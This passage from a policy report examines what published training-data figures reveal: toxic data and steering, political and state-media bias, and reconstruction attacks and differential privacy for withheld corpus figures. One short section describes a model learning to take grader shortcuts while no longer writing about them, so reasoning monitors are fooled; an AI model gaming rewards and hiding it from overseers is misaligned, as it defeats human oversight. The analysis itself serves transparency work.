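Developers could publish the share of toxic text in their training data, which is a fair guide to how toxic a base model's output will be. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The more of it they added, the more toxic the base model's output became.

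The researchers then applied a correction while the models generated text. The method finds the parts of a model whose activations best distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifts those activations away from toxicity. With this correction, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, but toxicity rose again once the amount of 4chan text passed a certain point.

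This is probably because a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. Li and colleagues tested whether the representation was more distinct by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers identified toxic text slightly but significantly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none.

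An analyst who knew only that one chatbot's training corpus contained 10% toxic text and another's contained none could easily misjudge which chatbot was more toxic. That percentage would be informative only alongside a description of how the developer corrected the model, and ideally test results from before and after the correction. The percentage would matter more for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the correction. If the model was trained on a lot of toxic text, they could get back the base model's worse behaviour.

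This experiment used a very small model and one extreme source, so it is weak evidence that developers should add toxic text to a leading model's training data. It is better evidence that a low share of toxic text does not prove a model is safe. A law that punished developers for a high share could push them to filter out text that would have made their models easier to correct.

### A penalty in the wrong place

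Some behaviour comes from the training process and cannot be seen in the data. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a grader without doing the task properly. The developer mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, meaning the notes it produces while working towards an answer.

The model could then learn to stop writing about its shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and think the penalty was working.

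The documents, tasks and mixture could be the same whether the penalty was in the right place or the wrong one. Even a complete copy of the training data would therefore give an analyst no reason to suspect that the model's reasoning had become less reliable.

The relevant facts are what training rewarded or penalised, and which parts of the model's output each penalty applied to. Developers could state in one sentence whether they penalise the content of their models' reasoning, without revealing how they design their rewards. But a developer that penalised it by accident could deny doing so in good faith. An auditor would need the training code or logs to catch the mistake, and the public would need the developer to report it.

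## Whether data figures predict political, cultural and language bias

Political lean is easier to trace from data to model than deception is, because researchers can place a document and a model's answer on the same scale. Researchers who have done this find that models mostly lean the way their data does. This finding is of limited use to an analyst, because the large English corpora that researchers have examined all lean the same way, and post-training can change a model's lean.

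### How closely the lean follows the data

OLMo models come with all their training data, so outsiders can compare the models with the data. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, began with OLMo 2. They drew 299,915 English documents at random from its main pretraining corpus, leaving out code, and had a language model label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. It labelled 12,790 as left-leaning and 4,644 as right-leaning.

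A later version of the study covers four datasets from different stages of OLMo 3's training, plus The Pile and RefinedWeb, two public corpora used to train other models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining corpora and by 4.47 and 6.29 to 1 in the two post-training datasets. Political text made up only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training ones.

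The researchers then compared the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare, and law and order. For each issue, they measured how far the documents and the model each supported or opposed the policy. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, which trained on The Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

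Each of these correlations compares only eight issues within one model. They show that a model tends to take its firmest stances on the issues where its data leans most strongly, but not that a model with a more left-leaning corpus ends up further left than its competitors. The four pretraining corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own.

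*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers on 32 issues from US Supreme Court cases. The answers of two OLMo models correlated with their own training corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with American public opinion. The answers of GPT-4o, whose corpus is secret, also correlated significantly with OLMo's corpus. An analyst could therefore guess the general lean of an English-language model without any disclosure, and would learn more from figures on subjects where corpora differ.

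### Changing the data to test the cause

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested for a causal effect by training existing models further on politically slanted text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports that the slant of the text predicted how the models behaved on contested topics. Those models are long out of date, but newer experiments suggest the same.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) further trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia and another on the matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Simulated users with different politics then argued with each copy for five turns, and the researchers recorded how often the model accepted the user's argument. The Wikipedia copy accepted arguments from left-leaning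 users 13.1 percentage points more often than from right-leaning ones, after adjusting for factors such as the position the user defended. The Grokipedia copy accepted them 1.2 points less often. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1.

The two sets of articles covered the same subjects, so naming the encyclopedia would have been more informative than a table of topic shares, which would have looked much the same for both.

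Names and topics would not have helped much in predicting the bias caused by the datasets in Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers moved the model right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it left. They fine-tuned another version on 100 answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan. Extreme views appeared in 51% of that version's answers to open questions about groups of people, and in none of the original model's.

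They also wrote a set of balanced economics answers, which moved the model somewhat to the right too. A developer could therefore truthfully describe its post-training data as politically balanced even if that data had shifted the model's politics.

All these experiments added text to a model that had already finished pretraining, when new material may have an unusually large effect. They don't show how far a model's political leaning would shift if the right-leaning share of its pretraining data rose from 1.5% to 3%. *Rewriting History* (2025) edits chosen pretraining documents and retrains the model on them. This method could measure that shift, but the paper applies it to factual knowledge and gender bias, not politics.

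### State media and the language of the question

Comparisons between languages give better evidence that data has a distinctive effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with this news. That is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named.

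Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. An analyst who recognised every state outlet on the European template's list of domains would still miss most of this text.

To test the effect of scripted state news, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on different sets of Chinese documents and asked it about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to matter as well as the subject. The effect spread most to languages that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

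Commercial models behave as would be expected if they had learned from similar text. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Answers in a country's own language favoured its government more when its press was less free. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, reports that the pattern also holds for GPT-5.5.

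This can't prove that state media caused the difference in commercial models, since ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favorable to China than English writing is. But the different kinds of evidence are consistent, and they suggest that developers could publish the share of state-controlled media in each language's training data.

State media's share of training data can look very different when measured against one language instead of the whole corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If Uyghur were 0.01% of a corpus, Uyghur state media at that rate would be less than 0.002% of the whole, small enough to be lost in rounding, but more than a sixth of the corpus's Uyghur text.

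### When post-training supplies the lean

Bladon and Bent provide the main evidence against predicting bias from pretraining data. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models on disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5's base model showed no significant preference for or against China, although Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining data as mainly Chinese. Its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

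An analyst who predicted a pro-China model from the share of Chinese text would have been right about the chat version, but for the wrong reason. The same prediction would have failed for the other three Chinese families, whose chat versions were close to neutral or leaned slightly against China. Bladon and Bent accept that the base models they tested might have a bias that multiple-choice questions don't reveal, so their result doesn't rule out the effect Waight and colleagues found.

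Governments can also act on developers directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A developer could comply through post-training alone, and the model's pretraining figures would then not show the restriction.

### Filters that change whose text remains

A developer's filters can change whose writing a model learns from without changing the list of sources. C4 lost text associated with minorities partly because its makers discarded any page containing a word on a block list. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this disproportionately removed text in African American Language, the dialect associated with many Black Americans. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that newer corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect. It also tests 16 automated filters on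 texts in the dialect, because many developers now use trained classifiers instead of a word list like C4's.

Classifiers can have the same fault for less obvious reasons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Language identification software is also unreliable for minority dialects and rarer languages, so developers can lose these texts before judging their quality.

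The effect is simple to calculate. If a dialect makes up a share s of the documents before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction a of them and a fraction b of everything else, its share afterwards is

s′ = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If the dialect makes up 1% of documents before filtering, and the filter keeps 10% of those documents but 30% of the others, the dialect's share falls to about 0.34%.

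Some filters are meant to reduce bias. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered its Russian-language data by topic to keep out state propaganda, including text that justified military aggression. They treated other languages differently because writers in those languages could express a range of views on the same topics. Removal rates by language and topic would reveal this decision.

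### Two classifiers, two leans

Political balance is much harder to measure than language. Ceron and colleagues checked their text labels with a second method, which counted political articles by the usual lean of the outlet that published them. By this method, left-leaning outlets supplied about 5.5 times as many documents as right-leaning ones in OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 6.1 times as many in RefinedWeb. The ratio based on text labels was at most 2.55 to 1 in every pretraining corpus. Both methods are reasonable, but the second covered 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. It also left out blogs, which supplied a larger share of the right-leaning text in OLMo 2's data.

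Two classifiers could even disagree about the direction. In a test on news articles that people had labelled, one of the language models Ceron and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-27B, recognised 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones. Suppose it examined a corpus with 30,000 left-leaning and 25,000 right-leaning documents, and a second classifier recognised 70% of each. Ignoring false alarms, they would report:

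| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 30,000 | 25,000 | Left |
| First classifier | 15,300 | 18,250 | Right |
| Second classifier | 21,000 | 17,500 | Left |

An auditor could correct for this in much the same way as for hazardous text, but would need a separate recall figure for each side. The rates above come only from American news articles.

The categories are also American, because the instructions to the classifier defined left as Democratic and right as Republican. A British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service might therefore count as left-leaning. It would be better to report how many documents support or oppose particular policies, which readers in any country could interpret for themselves.

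### Figures that would help

Developers rarely publish even each language's share of the training data, which is the easiest of these four figures to measure.

| Figure | How to measure it | What it could warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each language | Tokens used at each stage of training | Poor performance, or reliance on a few sources |
| Country of origin and state media, within each language | Publisher's country, plus a search for copied passages | Answers that favour a government in its own language |
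| Removal rate by dialect and by group mentioned | The same filter run on comparable samples | Communities whose writing the filter discards |
| Support and opposition on contested policies | Named classifier, with error rates for each side | One-sided answers |

The third figure needs separate rates for text that a group wrote and text that mentions the group. For example, a filter could keep most pages by gay writers but remove many health pages that discuss gay men. The fourth figure needs separate values for pretraining and post-training, because the small post-training datasets in Ceron and colleagues' study were the most lopsided.

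### Testing the model directly

A sceptic could argue that data figures are unnecessary because anyone can ask a chatbot about taxes or abortion. Testing a model directly also captures the effects of post-training, which data figures predict badly. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play in several stages and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last. Direct tests like this are clearly better than any data figure for finding out which way a chatbot leans on familiar American issues.

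But the bias a test finds can depend on how the tester asks the questions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier tests overstated models' leftward lean and that small changes in format can shift the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), most runs moved slightly towards the centre when the prompt said that the questions were a political test. Tam argues in *The Neutral Mask* (2026) that tests which force a model to agree or disagree may create the lean they measure. When Tam let Llama 3.1 8B finish open-ended sentences, its chat version gave balanced answers.

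A test also covers only the questions and languages that testers thought to include. Few testers are likely to question a chatbot in Uyghur, but if a developer disclosed that a high share of its Uyghur training data came from state media, they would know to do so and on which subjects.

Data figures can also help explain a test result. If a model favours Vietnam's government in Vietnamese, its developer might need to find more independent Vietnamese text or change the model's post-training, but the test score would be the same in both cases. The figures won't always identify the cause, since *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* also cites research in which training larger models to be truthful made them lean further left.

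Finally, post-training can hide a political lean without removing it. Llama 3.1's base version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat version gave a neutral description. Tam scored both versions' activations on 84 prompts along a direction that separates Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base version and 0.40 in the chat version. But the chat version still had the direction, and earlier work had made it write more partisan text by strengthening that direction, which anyone who downloads the model could also do.

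Some bias survives post-training in plain sight, though a political quiz would miss it. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted texts from political parties, using datasets in 37 languages. Their main measure was perplexity, which for a text t of L tokens is

PPL = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to the text. A lower figure means better prediction. The models predicted social democratic parties' texts best and did worse on those of far-right and nationalist parties. Perplexities for the base and chat versions correlated at 0.99, so post-training had hardly changed the ranking. The models also tended to translate speeches less well when they came from parties whose texts they predicted badly. Lerner and Yvon didn't examine the training data, but their result suggests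 that the bias comes from pretraining.

If the developer of an open-weight model also releases the base version, outsiders can examine it for biases that post-training may have hidden. They can't do this with most closed models, because developers usually offer only the post-trained version. For those models, figures about the pretraining data may be the only public clue to such biases.

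## Whether hidden figures can be reconstructed from published ones

Any published figure that helps a safety analyst may also help a rival work out the figures a developer has withheld. In a reconstruction attack, an attacker writes each published figure as an equation and solves for the missing ones, without breaking into the developer's systems.

### Solving for a withheld cell

In the fictional corpus, the office withheld four cells. Call the licensed and synthetic text on life sciences x and y, and the licensed and synthetic text on computer security u and v. Subtracting the published cells from the published totals gives, in billions of tokens:

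x + y = 100

u + v = 130

x + u = 100

y + v = 130

Any three of these equations imply the fourth, so a rival has only three independent equations for four unknowns and can't find a unique solution. But if it learns x, it can calculate the rest, because y = 100 − x, u = 100 − x and v = 30 + x. No cell can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 100.

Now suppose the developer's prose summary mentions that synthetic text makes up under 5% of its life-science text. The life-science total is 300, so y is below 15 and x must be between 85 and 100. The remark also narrows both computer security cells, which it didn't mention:

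| Hidden figure (billions of tokens) | True value | Range from the table alone | Range after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, licensed | 90 | 0–100 | 85–100 |
| Life sciences, synthetic | 10 | 0–100 | 0–15 |
| Computer security, licensed | 10 | 0–100 | 0–15 |
| Computer security, synthetic | 120 | 30–130 | 115–130 |

A rival now knows that more than half of the developer's text on computer security is synthetic. The publisher that supplied 8 billion tokens of licensed life-science text can also tell that the other publishers together supplied between 77 and 92 billion. The midpoint of that range is less than 6% above the largest publisher's actual 80 billion, well within the 10% margin that the p% rule was meant to preserve.

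The table was safe when the office published it, and a remark about synthetic text looks harmless. A developer's lawyers might write the European summary while its researchers write the technical report, and the two groups might not check each other's statements. The missing fact can also come from outside the company. If the largest publisher told its shareholders that it had licensed 80 billion tokens of journal articles to the developer, anyone could narrow x to between 80 and 100.

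Readers can narrow down a hidden figure in the same way if two forms report it in different ranges. If one country's form puts the life-science share at 1% to 5% and another's puts it at 2.5% to 10%, the share must be between 2.5% and 5%. Governments would protect developers better by agreeing on one set of ranges.

Analysts can use this arithmetic too. The example form gave hazardous biology as 0.03% of the text before filtering and 0.0006% after. If the developer also published the corpus sizes, 12,000 billion tokens before filtering and 10,000 billion after, an analyst could calculate that between 1.3% and 2.2% of the flagged text remained, allowing for rounding.

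Before publishing anything, an office can check for leaks by calculating the range of possible values for each hidden figure. A linear programming solver (software that finds the largest or smallest value allowed by a set of equations and limits) can do this, and it should take seconds because a corpus table has so few unknowns. Collecting everything the developer and its suppliers have already said, including in prose, would take much longer.

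### What changes between versions reveal

Developers often build a new corpus by adding to the last one, so a rival can subtract the old published figures from the new ones to work out what was added. Suppose the fictional corpus grows from 10,000 billion tokens to 10,400 billion, and its life-science text from 300 billion to 380 billion. Life sciences make up 80 billion of the 400 billion new tokens, or 20%, even though their share of the whole corpus rises only from 3% to about 3.7%. A rival might reasonably guess that the developer had licensed a large archive of journals.

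Deletions can reveal even more. Suppose a newspaper group announces that its licence has ended, and the published total for licensed text then falls from 1,000 billion tokens to 960 billion. If nothing else changed, the group had supplied 40 billion tokens.

Rounding gives only partial protection. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the life-science share rises from 3% to 4%, and a rival that knows the exact corpus sizes can calculate that the developer added between 14 billion and 218 billion tokens on life sciences. With a fixed band of 1% to 5%, both versions get the same entry and the rival learns almost nothing about the change. Bands can still reveal shares that are close to a boundary. If a small update moves a developer from the 1–5% band to the next one up, its share was probably close to 5% both times.

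### How many answers are too many

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, worked out how accurate a set of answers can be before it gives away the database behind it. Their database has n records, each of which is 0 or 1. An attacker picks any group of records, q, and asks how many of them are 1s. The true answer is

a(q) = Σ dᵢ, for all i in q

where dᵢ is the value of record i. The owner protects the data by giving an answer that may be wrong by up to B.

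Suppose the attacker can ask how many records are 1 in every possible group, and each answer is within B of the true count. The attacker then looks for any candidate database whose counts are all within B of the answers. That candidate differs from the real database in at most 4B records. Take the k records that are 1 in the real database and 0 in the candidate. The real count for this group is k and the candidate's is 0. The owner's answer is within B of both, so k can't be more than 2B. The same reasoning applies to records that are 0 in the real database and 1 in the candidate, which gives 4B in total. With a million records and errors of up to 1,000, the attacker would get at least 99.6% of the records right.

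A real attacker could not ask about all 2ⁿ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if B is much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover nearly the whole database with far fewer questions, a number that grows only as a power of n. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's plain version of the result: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy".

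A disclosure form might contain 100 figures, which is far too few to recover a corpus of 10 billion documents. But it could reveal the recipe, because a recipe is itself a short list of numbers. If a rival wants 24 topic shares and the form lists all 24 accurately, the rival can read them without a reconstruction attack.

The finer details of a recipe are easier to protect. A corpus sorted by WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats and by three source types has 1,728 cells. Publishing only the totals for each topic, format and source type gives a rival 49 independent equations for the unknown cells. Publishing every two-way table, such as topics by source type, gives 670. Even then, many solutions remain, though empty cells and outside facts would rule out a lot of them.

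### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested whether the individual records of 308.7 million people could be reconstructed from its own published tables (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*). The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, most of them for single blocks, the smallest areas it uses. To protect confidentiality, it had swapped some households between areas and assumed that combining people's records into tables would provide the remaining protection.

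In the simplest case, a record can be reconstructed without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gave the resident's race, another gave sex and age group, and a third showed that the resident wasn't Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives a full record that none of them contains on its own. For larger blocks, the researchers turned 34 sets of tables into equations and used a solver to find a group of people who satisfied all of them.

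The researchers then calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible, and an attacker could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. When they compared their reconstruction with the real census responses, 91.9% of records matched on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only 46.6% matched when they used exact age, because most block tables gave ages in groups.

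Reconstructed records have no names, so to identify people, an attacker has to link the records to a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker can then learn each person's race and ethnicity. The researchers first used marketing databases from around 2010. They linked 166 million people and got 68 million right, or 24% of the people on the list. Then they used accurate details from the census itself, to represent a well-informed attacker, and linked 268 million people and got 208.5 million right, or 76%.

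These totals sound alarming, but critics pointed out that nobody had compared them with guesswork. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated a random reconstruction and found that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* used an even simpler method, which was to assume that everyone belongs to the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The Bureau's researchers later tried this kind of guess themselves:

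| People the attacker linked | Number | Attack correct | Guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, using marketing data | 166 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone, using accurate data | 268 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| People unlike their neighbours, using accurate data | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The first two rows show that the critics were right about the national totals. An attacker with marketing data would have done slightly better by guessing.

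The last row is the Bureau's reply to the criticism about chance. It covers people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, who were the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block had only one solution. Guessing is almost always wrong about these people, while the attack rarely is. Abowd and colleagues argue that a guess based on the neighbours reveals nothing about someone's own census answers, because an attacker would make the same guess if that person had never filled in the form. An attack on an unusual person works only because that person filled in the form. The reply is convincing, but it applies to only about 1% of the population.

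Critics also argued that the solutions weren't unique. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, found a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each attaching different identities to the records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), a reply from the Bureau's side, says that he used the wrong version of the data format and chose an unrepresentative block. The proof that 70% of blocks have only one solution seems to answer the objection for those blocks. For the others, an attacker can run the reconstruction many times and give more weight to records that keep appearing, as the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains.

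The criticism most relevant to training data is that the Bureau divided its tables too finely. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, point out that it had published exact population totals for more than 6 million blocks. They argue that this exposed people more than the choice of protection method did, and that the Bureau should have compared swapping with newer methods at the same level of detail. They also defend withholding cells, because a well-known demonstration recovered withheld figures only from a table whose makers had hidden too few other cells.

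In a table of topics by source, some cells contain one dominant publisher, just as some census blocks contain one household. The form sketched earlier omits this table, which probably protects publishers better than any amount of rounding would.

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case in which an outsider used decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. But an AI developer's rivals have a stronger motive to reconstruct hidden figures, and company data has proved vulnerable. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) combined Brazil's published trade figures and re-identified some companies' transactions with certainty. It identified 28 transactions worth $24.6 million in the city of Ouro Branco alone.

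### Differential privacy and the 2020 census

The Census Bureau responded to its own attack by adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one record. A method M for publishing results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, a result can be at most about 11% more likely with a person's record than with a different one in its place. If ε is 1, it can be up to 2.7 times as likely.

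The usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. The average size of the noise is

Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one record can change the figure. For a simple count, Δ is 1. The budgets for separate figures add up, so a statistical office that wants a total ε of 1 for ten figures can give each one only 0.1, and has to add ten times as much noise to each.

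The 2020 system protected well against the Bureau's own attack. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, the attack was correct for only 22% of the unusual people it linked, hardly better than a random guess weighted by the block's population (20%). Swapping half of all homes to new locations instead left the attack correct for 78% of them, and made most of the statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Withholding cells under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts.

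Many people who use census data still thought it lost too much accuracy. The 2020 system put random errors into population counts for every area smaller than a state, though the Census Bureau had promised in 2017 to keep block counts exact. Alabama sued with the support of 16 other states, arguing that the errors would damage the data, but judges rejected the case because nobody could prove harm before the data came out. The Bureau maintains that the published figures are accurate enough for drawing districts.

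Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also question how much privacy the noise provides. One of the inventors of differential privacy had suggested values of ε around 0.01 to 1.1, but they found Census Bureau documents giving 19.61 in 2021 and 39.907 in 2022. At 19.61, the formula would allow a result to be about 330 million times as likely with one person's record as with another's, which is almost no formal guarantee. The Bureau has better evidence from its test, in which the noise stopped one particular attack, though that doesn't prove it would stop every other attack.

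The Department of Commerce has since ended the argument with an order that bans both noise and swapping, as the Census Bureau explains. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. APDU says the order has already indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main yearly household survey. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts think the ban makes it harder, or even impossible, to publish useful figures for small areas while keeping people's answers secret.

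An office outside the department could still add noise to figures about training data. But differential privacy would not help developers much, even where it is legal.

### Why differential privacy doesn't hide a recipe

Differential privacy hides whether one record is in the data, but it does little to hide a recipe, which is a fact about all the records. Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, of which 300 million, or 3%, are about life sciences. Adding or removing one document changes that count by one, so with ε = 1 the noise averages about one document. The office might publish 300,000,001, and a rival would calculate the share as 3.00000001%.

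Publishing more figures hardly changes this. If the office spread the same budget over 100 figures, the noise on each would average 100 documents, which changes a share by a millionth of a percentage point. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the corpus contained a particular document, as the method is designed to ensure, but the developer would still have published its recipe almost exactly.

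The office could instead protect each publisher's whole contribution. It would treat two corpora as neighbours if they differed by all the text from one publisher, which in the fictional corpus could be as much as 80 billion tokens. With ε = 1, the noise on the life-science total would average 80 billion tokens, against a true figure of 300 billion. The noise would exceed 240 billion about one time in twenty, so the published total would be of little use to a safety analyst.

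The office could reduce the noise by counting no more than a fixed number of tokens from any publisher. With a limit of 10 billion, the noise would average only 10 billion tokens. But the office would leave out 70 billion of the largest publisher's 80 billion tokens, so the life-science total would be 230 billion before noise is added, instead of 300 billion.

Protecting the developer itself, as the only contributor to its own table, would be worse still, because the published result would have to look much the same whatever the corpus contained. Suppose the office asks whether more than 1 billion tokens of hazardous biology remain after filtering. With ε = 1, even the most reliable method gives the true answer with a probability of 73%. If the office asks ten such questions and splits the privacy budget equally among them, each answer has only a 52.5% chance of being true, barely better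 than a coin toss.

### Methods that protect aggregate facts

Other methods start from the fact that someone wants to hide. The most general is Pufferfish, which Daniel Kifer, who later worked on the Census Bureau's attack, and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012. An office using it has to make three choices:

1. It lists the secrets, such as how much licensed life-science text a developer has.
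2. It chooses pairs of values that rivals shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as 80 billion and 100 billion tokens.
3. It describes what rivals might already believe about how the data came about, as a set of probability distributions.

For every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ in that set and every possible result ω, the method has to satisfy

Pr[M = ω | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M = ω | sⱼ, θ]

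and the same with the two secrets exchanged. The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares two values of an aggregate fact instead of two databases that differ in one record.

In 2017, Song, Wang and Chaudhuri described a general way to meet this standard. The publisher measures how far the published figure could shift if the secret changed from one value to the other, and adds noise in proportion. If the licensed text rose from 80 billion tokens to 100 billion and nothing else changed, the life-science total would rise by 20 billion. With ε = 1, the noise would average 20 billion tokens in either direction, or about 7% of the total. A figure unconnected to the secret, perhaps the share of text in Korean, would need no noise.

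The Pufferfish standard is much closer to what developers and analysts need, but its protection depends on how accurate its assumptions are. Suppose developers that license more journals also tend to crawl more scientific websites, so that each extra licensed token usually comes with another from the web. The total would then rise by 40 billion tokens, and the office would need twice as much noise. The office also has to anticipate what rivals know, and a remark like the one about synthetic text could invalidate its calculation. Two releases that each meet the standard can fail it when combined, which is a serious drawback for developers that publish new figures with every model.

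Attribute privacy, which Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings proposed in 2020, applies the Pufferfish privacy framework to the properties of a whole dataset. Their example is a hospital that wants to share data without revealing its death rate. One version of the definition protects a property of the particular dataset, such as the share of legal text in a corpus. The other protects the process that produced the data, such as a developer's general policy of favouring legal text.

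The amount of noise required depends on how closely the published figure is related to the hidden one. Suppose that, among plausible corpora, those with 10% legal text average 4 percentage points more English than those with 1%. An office that published the English share would have to add noise of roughly 4 points to hide which kind of corpus the developer had. That much noise would be tolerable for an English share of 60%, but it would obscure a Korean share of 1%. The office would also have to estimate such relationships from very few corpora, most of which are secret.

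Summary statistic privacy measures the danger more directly. Lin, Wang, Sekar and Fanti introduced it in 2023 for companies that want to share data while hiding a figure such as an average. It is the highest chance an attacker could have of guessing the hidden figure to within a chosen tolerance. To lower that chance, they divide the figure's possible values into intervals and release the same result for every value in an interval.

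The bands in the disclosure form work in much the same way, so this measure roughly shows how well they protect a developer. Suppose a rival sees that the life-science share is between 1% and 5%, considers every value in that band equally likely, and wants to guess the share to within half a percentage point. Its best guess covers one point out of four, so it has a 25% chance of being right. A band of 2% to 4% would give the analyst more information, but it would also raise the rival's chance to 50%. Both chances would be higher if the rival already had reason to expect a share of around 3%.

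Fixed bands still look the most practical. They don't require the office to publish a number it knows is wrong, readers can understand them without knowing statistics, and even the Department of Commerce's order allows them. But the calculation depends on a guess about what rivals believe, and it covers only one release at a time.

No developer or regulator appears to have used Pufferfish, attribute privacy or summary statistic privacy to publish figures about a language model's training corpus. These methods would be fairly easy to test on an open corpus such as OLMo's. Before a new open corpus is released, an office could publish figures protected by these methods, invite other developers to reconstruct the recipe, and compare their answers with the real recipe.

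## What rivals can already infer from the model itself

A rival can work out part of a developer's recipe before the developer publishes any figures, because a model and the software around it carry traces of the training data. Publishing a figure therefore does harm only to the extent that it adds to what a capable rival could find out anyway. If a rival can already estimate that 40% of a corpus isn't in English, publishing that number does the developer very little harm.

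What rivals can infer from a model also affects what the law protects. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and it doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper. California's definition omits the "readily ascertainable" test, but a company accused of taking a secret can still raise the point in its defence. Developers' terms of use may forbid customers to reverse-engineer a model, which makes it less clear that doing so counts as proper means.

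### Documents, text and mixtures

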